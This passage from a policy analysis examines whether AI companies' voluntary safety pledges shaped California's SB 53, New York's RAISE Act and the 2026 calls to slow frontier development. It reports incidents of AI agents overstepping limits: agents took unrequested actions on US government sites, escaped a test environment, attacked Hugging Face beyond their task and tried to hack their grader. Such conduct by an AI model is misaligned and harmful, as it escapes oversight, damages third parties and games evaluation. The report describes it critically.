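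The main duties are also nearly identical. In both states, large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers the same ten topics, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. Under California's version, as quoted in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, a company must describe how it "approaches" these topics, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

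The companies' voluntary promises influenced the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which sets out one way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. The promises cannot explain why the EU has the Act itself, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before any of them were made. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must still obey the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers.

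| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 (signatories) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | No | Promise | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| Stop if risks are too high | No | Promise | Duty, by the company's own criteria | No | No |
| Testing by outsiders | Promise | Promise | Duty, with exceptions | Describe the company's approach | Describe the company's approach |
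| Security of model weights | Promise | Promise | Duty | Describe it and follow the description | Describe it and follow the description |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | None | None | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | None | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The state laws improved on the promises in several ways. Companies must not make misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and they must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. They must also publish their report on a new model by the day the model is released. The White House commitments set no deadline, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025.

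The largest omission from SB 53 is the promise to stop when the risk is too high. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law gives a company no duty to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even one it finds in a model already in use. That is slightly too harsh, because the company must follow its own framework, which may commit it to act. But the company can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 binds a company to a promise only until the company withdraws it.

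A company can also separate its legal obligations from its ambitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to separate documents, including the company's published Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic is open about this arrangement, which may simply reflect different legal definitions. Still, once a state can fine a company for breaking its framework, the company has a reason to include only the promises it is most confident it can keep.

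### How California's law weakened New York's

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53. It barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and legislators agreed to bring it into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban. It also lowers the fines and omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

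California's law, SB 53, probably made New York's more likely to be enacted, but also weaker. It gave New York's hesitant governor, Kathy Hochul, a finished text that companies were already preparing to follow, and that text became the obvious compromise. Hochul might have demanded a weaker bill anyway. But without SB 53, she and the legislature might have agreed on a stricter law or failed to agree at all.

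New York kept a few provisions that California lacks. Its deadline for reporting serious incidents is 72 hours, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report from 2028, including any changes to the law it recommends. The department can also write further rules. This is a modest version of the Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits.

The computing threshold in both states' laws came from a government order instead of a company promise. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure DLA Piper (2025) traces to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the companies' promises were not revoked. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure.

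### Did the companies do what they promised?

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then looked for evidence in the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to supplement their reading. A company scored a point only if its documents showed that the answer was yes.

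The average score was 53 per cent, or about 16 of the 30 questions. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had joined only that July, came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places. The worst results were on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure visible compliance. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not evidence that they had kept their other promises, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so a promise about model weights hardly applied to them. Nor do the scores measure whether the promises changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom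 found the same problem with using good compliance as evidence that any agreement has had an effect.

Still, the low score for security helps explain one requirement the state laws added. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they protect their model weights, although they may leave out details that would help an attacker. In the White House commitments, companies promised to protect their weights but not to describe how, which is why Wang and colleagues could find so little information.

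Companies have been slow to keep other promises. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either has a framework or does not. Twenty companies had signed by February 2025, the deadline for publishing a framework. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft, said a final version would follow within three months, and published one in August. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, March 2026) counted 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, so at least eight signatories were more than a year late.

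By then the more important change was in what the frameworks promised.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped its pledge to pause. It said it would keep its existing protections whatever its rivals did. But it turned the costlier safeguards planned for more capable models, such as security against theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive as giving the reason that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

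According to Williams and Freund, the pledge had an escape clause in every version of the policy. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and say so publicly.

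Such a clause can spread restraint or remove it, depending largely on where companies start. Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar, the imaginary companies from earlier, are each willing to use strict safeguards if the others do. If all three begin with strict safeguards and may relax them when a rival is careless, they stay strict until one becomes careless. If Cedar does, Birch may relax its safeguards in response, and Alder may then relax its own because both rivals have. If all three begin with lighter safeguards and promise to tighten them once every rival is strict, each waits for the others and none tightens its safeguards.

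A company that cannot tell what its rivals are doing has no grounds for relaxing strict safeguards or tightening light ones, so uncertainty leaves it where it started. Anthropic's rewrite of its promise moved the company from the strict starting point to the lighter one for future safeguards. Williams and Freund notice this change, which matters more than the promise's conditions because the earlier version also had conditions.

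The current policy has three commitments that depend on rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in highly capable models | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All rivals with highly capable models can make such an argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
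| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The commitment that applies to a company in the lead addresses the problem of who goes first. But like the leader's pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it depends on a large lead, so it has no effect when the top companies are close together.

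The commitment to match careful rivals requires strong evidence about all of them. If Anthropic had an 80 per cent chance of getting that evidence about any one careful rival, it would have a 64 per cent chance of getting it for two rivals and only a 33 per cent chance for five. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. The promise would be much more useful if companies could inspect each other.

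Both commitments also apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The promise to copy improvements that place little burden on the company has no such limit, so it is the most likely to have an effect soon. It would spread the least burdensome safeguards.

### Was the revision a broken promise?

Critics such as Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argue that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund think many readers took the pledge to pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They also worry that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

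In its defence, Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also found that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Laboratory trials were slower, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it.

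Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively but came to accept much of this. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it would not honour. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some internal models and in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks going ahead is justified. However, Anthropic still largely judges itself, because outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

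The old pledge was a weak signal in Kydd's sense, because Anthropic never had to pause while rivals continued. Withdrawing it was more informative, because other developers now know that the company most associated with such pledges does not expect to stop alone. That gives them less reason to promise that they will. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might still pause in cases its policy does not list, but this is too uncertain for rivals to plan around.

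The policy did change behaviour while the stricter version was in force. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched the filters on in May 2025, and says that some other companies have since built similar ones. Restraint spread by example in this case, but only in a form that was practical for companies to adopt, which a pause would not have been.

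### Drafts for a law or a way to put one off

The similar wording in the California and New York laws is good evidence that the companies' promises served as drafts. Companies had spent two years working out what a framework should contain, so legislators could require one without inventing it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* finds that much of SB 53 requires practices that major companies already claimed to follow, so less careful rivals must now follow them too. Anthropic supported the bill. Several trade groups opposed it or asked for changes, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

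The case that voluntary promises delay binding rules begins with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the California State Assembly, it would have required reasonable safeguards and outside audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. An earlier Assembly analysis found that the bill's required risk assessments broadly matched what developers "already claim to implement". Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, months after promising in Seoul not to deploy models whose risks they could not control.

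The companies could have made the Seoul promise sincerely and still opposed SB 1047. A company may be willing to judge for itself what risk is intolerable but not to let a court decide, and the bill also raised the prospect of lawsuits. Their opposition does suggest, though, that they valued the freedom a voluntary promise left them. Newsom agreed that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, and he did not argue that the companies' promises had made a law unnecessary. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models.

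The surveys by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz suggest that the promises might have weakened support for SB 1047, but nobody has shown that they did. Legislators in California and New York passed strong bills despite companies' promises, and both governors then preferred something closer to what companies were already doing.

The 2023 promises led to very little at the federal level. The White House had described them as a step towards federal law, but President Trump wanted fewer rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Governor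 Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later.

A federal law could also turn the state laws from a minimum into a maximum. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, an early, shallow rule would block deeper ones across the country. When Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised SB 53 as a national model, its concern was this danger more than the law's value as a first step in one state.

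By June 2026, at least one of the companies, Anthropic, wanted more than transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that it was time to move to "more serious and binding regulation". Under the company's proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models, and the government could block a model that failed. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

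Amodei presents this as the next stage of a plan. On this account, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have burdened companies and still missed the real dangers. Transparency rules would reveal the risks so that legislators could target them, and if that is what happened, the early rules worked as intended.

But Amodei's evidence for acting now is the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, not anything companies had reported under SB 53. That model would probably have changed the argument even without the state laws. The new proposal also brings back outside scrutiny and a way to stop dangerous releases, two of the main elements of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed nearly two years earlier. People who think the voluntary stage delayed binding rules can point to that gap. Amodei would answer that a 2024 law might have tested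 for the wrong things, and SB 1047's broad standard of "unreasonable risk" lends that answer some support.

The earlier promises may yet make the stricter rules easier to write. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill drafted in July 2026, builds on the companies' safety frameworks. Licensed outside bodies would judge whether each framework was adequate, which California and New York leave to the companies.

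## Did the AI companies' 2026 calls to slow down lead to matching steps?

Safety frameworks cover how a company will handle a dangerous model, but not how fast the industry should build the next one. In the second half of 2026, employees and then leaders of the main AI companies called for slower AI development. Rivals endorsed Anthropic's proposals within hours, and OpenAI copied one of Anthropic's promises. But by early December, there was little sign that any rival had made a sacrifice because Anthropic had made one.

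In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They wanted the ability to slow down later but did not yet ask for a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

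### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In his view, they could continue training but should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders should confirm that they had. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thought that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

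His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei called on governments to make its rivals do the same.

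Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported how quickly AI executives responded to the essay. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Musk runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Ninety minutes later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

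Altman went further than the other two. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported that he also backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping. The same day, Fortune published an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He had given the interview the day before, though his statement looked like a response to Amodei.

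### From endorsements to actions

Two weeks later OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. A few hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had taken unrequested actions on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Its agents had also escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

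This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The first came in July, after a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both pauses were real restraint, but they are poor evidence that OpenAI was matching Anthropic, because they followed OpenAI's own security failures and the first came well before Amodei's essay.

In October, Anthropic began to carry out its September promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work with employee-like access. Six of them received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

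On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation to slow the frontier and announced further voluntary measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees off teams that make models more capable and onto work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable, a measure that Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes as experimental.

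Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later that day, proposing shared limits on superintelligence. Lotz's report on the two essays mentions OpenAI's September pause but no new pause.

| | Endorsed | Promised | Done | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pacing through law and international agreements | Embedded evaluators; 14-day wait | Admitted six METR staff; put off pretraining; began moving over 100 staff | METR's published conclusions, with some evidence removed |
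| OpenAI | Pacing; shared limits on superintelligence | Embedded evaluators | Paused training in July and September, after its own incidents | Little beyond OpenAI's own statements |
| Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's plan | Nothing specific | No matching step reported | Nothing specific to check |
| SpaceXAI | Amodei's September essay | Nothing specific | No matching step reported | Nothing specific to check |

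Admitting evaluators is the closest thing to a matching step, but it is unclear how far OpenAI has gone beyond its promise. When Amodei reviewed progress on that part of the plan in the introduction to the November essay, he cited Anthropic's own evaluators and the White House accord, but named no rival that had admitted evaluators. Companies may have taken steps they have not announced.

### What six weeks costs and what it buys

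In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, six weeks would be nearly half its lead.

The delay appears to improve safety much less than its length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Each week of delay therefore postpones them by half a day at most. One likely reason is that Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research,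 so its staff can keep improving their methods while they wait and use the improvements when the run begins.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. It also acts directly on the process that worries Amodei most, in which each model helps to build a better one. Amodei suggests that a law should begin with a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated the median effect of both:

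| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up as AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic has so far adopted only the shorter wait, and only as an experiment.

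A rival trying to judge Anthropic's intentions should care more about how much the company gives up by delaying than about how much the delay improves safety. On the low estimate, research continues and the delay sets Anthropic's own progress back by only a few days, so a company intent on winning the race above all else could make the same gesture. Anthropic probably gives up more than that, since a product released six weeks late can lose customers even if research has hardly slowed. Moving more than 100 people out of capabilities work would take a larger sacrifice to imitate, because it slows the research itself. Together, these steps are better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than its old pledge to pause, which it never had to carry out. But the delay alone may still be too small a sacrifice to fall within Kydd's range of useful first steps.

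Amodei presents the measures as first steps towards following the proposed law voluntarily, and this is the better argument for them. Lifland also values the 14-day wait partly as practice. To carry it out, Anthropic has to decide which models advance the frontier, what counts as capabilities research, and how to keep a new model from being used in that research. Legislators or other companies could reuse the answers, much as California reused the safety frameworks. They might also reuse the 14-day figure. Once a leading company has shown that 14 days is workable, its rivals have an obvious counter-offer if legislators propose requiring 60 or 90.

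### What the evaluators can tell a rival

Outsiders can't easily see whether Anthropic is keeping either promise. A company can start a training run without telling anyone, and the 14-day wait affects only what happens inside the company. Amodei therefore describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

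METR's staff can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

That power clearly affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

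Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control, where inspectors often learn more than they came to check. An independent evaluator eases this difficulty because it can give a rival its verdict without revealing the underlying secrets, but the rival then has to trust the evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that nobody should trust METR, one such evaluator. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

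Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, and METR's right to publish partly addresses the complaint. METR still has no power to stop a training run, and Anthropic could presumably end a voluntary arrangement. These weaknesses matter a great deal if METR is supposed to act as a regulator, but less if its job is to confirm that a training run has not started or that researchers are observing a 14-day wait. Six people with good access might manage that, and they would need no authority. METR's November report could not confirm the delay, because Anthropic had not yet announced it.

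### Whom did Anthropic invite?

Osgood's plan for unilateral initiatives depends on inviting the other side to respond, but Amodei made his main requests to governments. In September he asked them to require other companies to let evaluators in, and in November he set out five principles for legislation.

Amodei relies on what he calls a "race to the top" to influence rivals, in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff, customers and favourable coverage. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company can spread restraint without being trusted, because rivals that do not follow lose good applicants.

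The evidence for this is Amodei's own account of thousands of job candidates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, which he thinks is a bad trade when even the best current practices are inadequate.

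OpenAI did address its rivals in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and requiring evidence of sufficient safeguards before a company passes each new level of capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

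Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little unfair, because the second principle could stop a company that lacked good safeguards. But a rival could accept both principles without changing what it does now, so its acceptance would reveal little.

### Self-interest, competition law and China

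David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspected the companies' motives from the start. On 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were an "election-season psyop" or an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Berkowitz also thought that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

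Anthropic has since met part of this challenge. It announced the delay almost four weeks after the midterm elections, and no law required it. But the company had already completed a record share sale on 19 November, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This made the timing easier because a delay could no longer frighten buyers, though Anthropic now has shareholders who may object to the next one. Even if its motive were selfish, the restraint would still have some value, because rivals need to know whether Anthropic will keep holding back, and a company that profits from a reputation for caution has a reason to.

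Competition law is a more practical obstacle, because rivals who jointly agree to hold back a product risk breaking it. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI could begin its safety work without an exemption. Unilateral steps have an advantage here, since Anthropic needed nobody's agreement to delay its own training run, but the advantage shrinks as companies match each other's steps more closely. When a company publicly offers to delay for another month if its rivals do the same, lawyers may regard the offer as an attempt to make a deal.

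None of the leaders who endorsed pacing on 12 September ran a Chinese company, and Berkowitz saw no similar change of mood in China. Amodei agrees that this limits how much American companies can slow down, because Chinese developers will overtake them if they slow down by more than their lead. President Trump drew a stronger conclusion in late September, saying the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

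A six-week delay fits easily within a lead of 6 to 12 months, even if it sets Anthropic back the full six weeks. About four such delays would use up a six-month lead. Mowshowitz replies that the US has room for reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far more than any American lead allows, and so reaches the opposite conclusion from Trump. Lifland argues that American developers should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and that the US should then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. On that view, Anthropic's delay is too short to convince China, whatever its effect on OpenAI.

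### Were the summer's incidents behind all of this?

The companies might have moved in the same direction without influencing each other, because they had all seen the same alarming events. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for the September essay. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. His other reason was that AI had been sharply speeding up AI research since about the summer, which all the leading companies could also see.

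The incidents account for both of OpenAI's pauses, but they explain the employees' statement less well, because its signatories wrote about the automation of AI research and mentioned no attack. The incidents also don't explain why three rival leaders endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, about two months after the attack. Musk in particular had the same information in August as on 12 September. Amodei's essay almost certainly determined when the endorsements came, even if the attack, an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and the coming elections had made the other leaders more willing to give them.

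Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it, and that the company acted to hold itself to a higher standard. But in September he had written that Anthropic had experienced similar, less severe incidents. Both companies that have visibly held back have therefore admitted to losing control of their agents in some way, as one would expect if incidents were driving the restraint. With only four companies to compare, this could easily be a coincidence.

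If a company with no recent incident delayed a major training run and cited Anthropic's delay as a reason, that would be much better evidence that one company's restraint can lead to another's. When OpenAI paused in September, it gave a different reason for future restraint, saying it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed and new problems appeared.

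## Have governments' AI agreements built on one another?

The companies that called for a slower pace in 2026 wanted governments to organise much of the slowdown. Governments have been making agreements about AI since 2023, and the later ones have reused much from the earlier ones, including a series of summits, a scientific report and a group of testing institutes. But countries have seldom agreed to do more than before. The most concrete promise between the US and China, a channel for reporting AI incidents, dates from September 2026 and drew little on earlier agreements.

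An agreement clearly builds on an earlier one if it reuses the earlier one's wording, institutions, verification methods or members and also commits governments to more. Reuse alone continues the process without deepening it.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm, and they promised to study the risks together and meet again. They accepted no limits on building or selling AI.

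The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, is the strongest example of one agreement building on another. Governments received the interim version of a scientific report they had commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Ten countries and the EU agreed that their new AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, would work together. Ministers from a larger group of countries planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before the following summit, and companies made their own promises about thresholds.

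But Seoul lost an important signatory when China attended without signing the declaration. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* suggests that China may have seen the process as too Western. One Chinese company, Zhipu, did sign the companies' promises, and Brookings thought Beijing was probably testing what would happen if it let its leading firms take part.

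The Paris summit in February 2025 dealt mainly with investment, access to AI and its environmental impact, and governments did not agree on thresholds there. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They credited the first two summits with advancing cooperation on safety and noted the companies' promises, but took on no new safety obligations themselves.

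The US and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and cautioned against working with authoritarian governments. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Tougher wording might have won over Britain, but it would have made an American signature even less likely. (Some observers suspected that Britain simply wanted to stay close to Washington, which its government denied.)

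The US came back a year later. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the US, Britain and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, so the US did not promise much by endorsing the declaration.

| Summit | Taken over from earlier summits | New demand on governments | Notable absences |
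|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Nothing | Study the risks together and meet again | None among the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, 2024 | The series; the scientific report | Link the institutes; propose risk thresholds | China did not sign the declaration |
| Paris, 2025 | The series; the finished report | None on safety | The US and Britain did not sign |
| Delhi, 2026 | The series; an updated report | None that binds | None among the leading AI powers |

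The American election of November 2024 probably contributed more to the fall in ambition after Seoul than anything in the earlier texts did. Still, the format did nothing to prevent that fall. Every signatory had to accept the same wording, and nobody could outvote a reluctant government, so hosts who wanted both the US and China to sign had to ask for very little. The inclusive treaty in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's example has the same weakness.

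### The institutes keep testing

Brookings called the safety institutes the most concrete outcome of the summits. Britain and the US announced theirs at the time of the Bletchley meeting, and others followed within months. Britain's institute grew out of an existing government taskforce, so the summit does not fully explain its creation. The network linking the institutes is easier to trace to the summits, because its founding document is the statement governments signed in Seoul.

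The statement signed in Seoul did not define specific goals or ways of working together, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, written shortly before the network's members first met in November 2024. The statement only listed things the institutes might do, such as coordinating research or developing tests jointly. The network's ten initial members were the EU and nine countries: the US, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but were not initial members, while Kenya joined without having signed.

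The institutes then developed a shared way of checking models, which the summits had not done. Their first joint exercise tested a Meta model, and later ones tested models in several languages and then AI agents. Each exercise drew on the one before. For example, the institutes learned that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result, so they needed common procedures before they could compare findings. Any agreement that limits what models can do would also need common procedures.

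Both leading institutes have since changed their names and their emphasis. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December. The American centre has also done work that serves competition with China. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less secure than American ones.

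The network has kept its staff and methods through a change of government in Washington, which few of the arms agreements did. But its members are mostly friendly countries, which have less need to check on one another than the US and China do, and China is not a member. The institutes also do not regulate companies. Brookings argued that a network would need agreed risk thresholds to improve safety much, and governments failed to settle those thresholds before Paris.

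### A treaty and a panel

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the US, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The treaty requires more than any summit declaration, but it did not grow out of the summits, since negotiations began in 2022, before Bletchley. The drafters took their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and many of their principles from older human rights law. They also made large concessions to attract members outside Europe. Governments may exempt activities that protect national security, and each party can choose how to deal with private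 companies, which build nearly all frontier AI. The treaty therefore does much less about the risks that concerned the Bletchley signatories than its binding form suggests.

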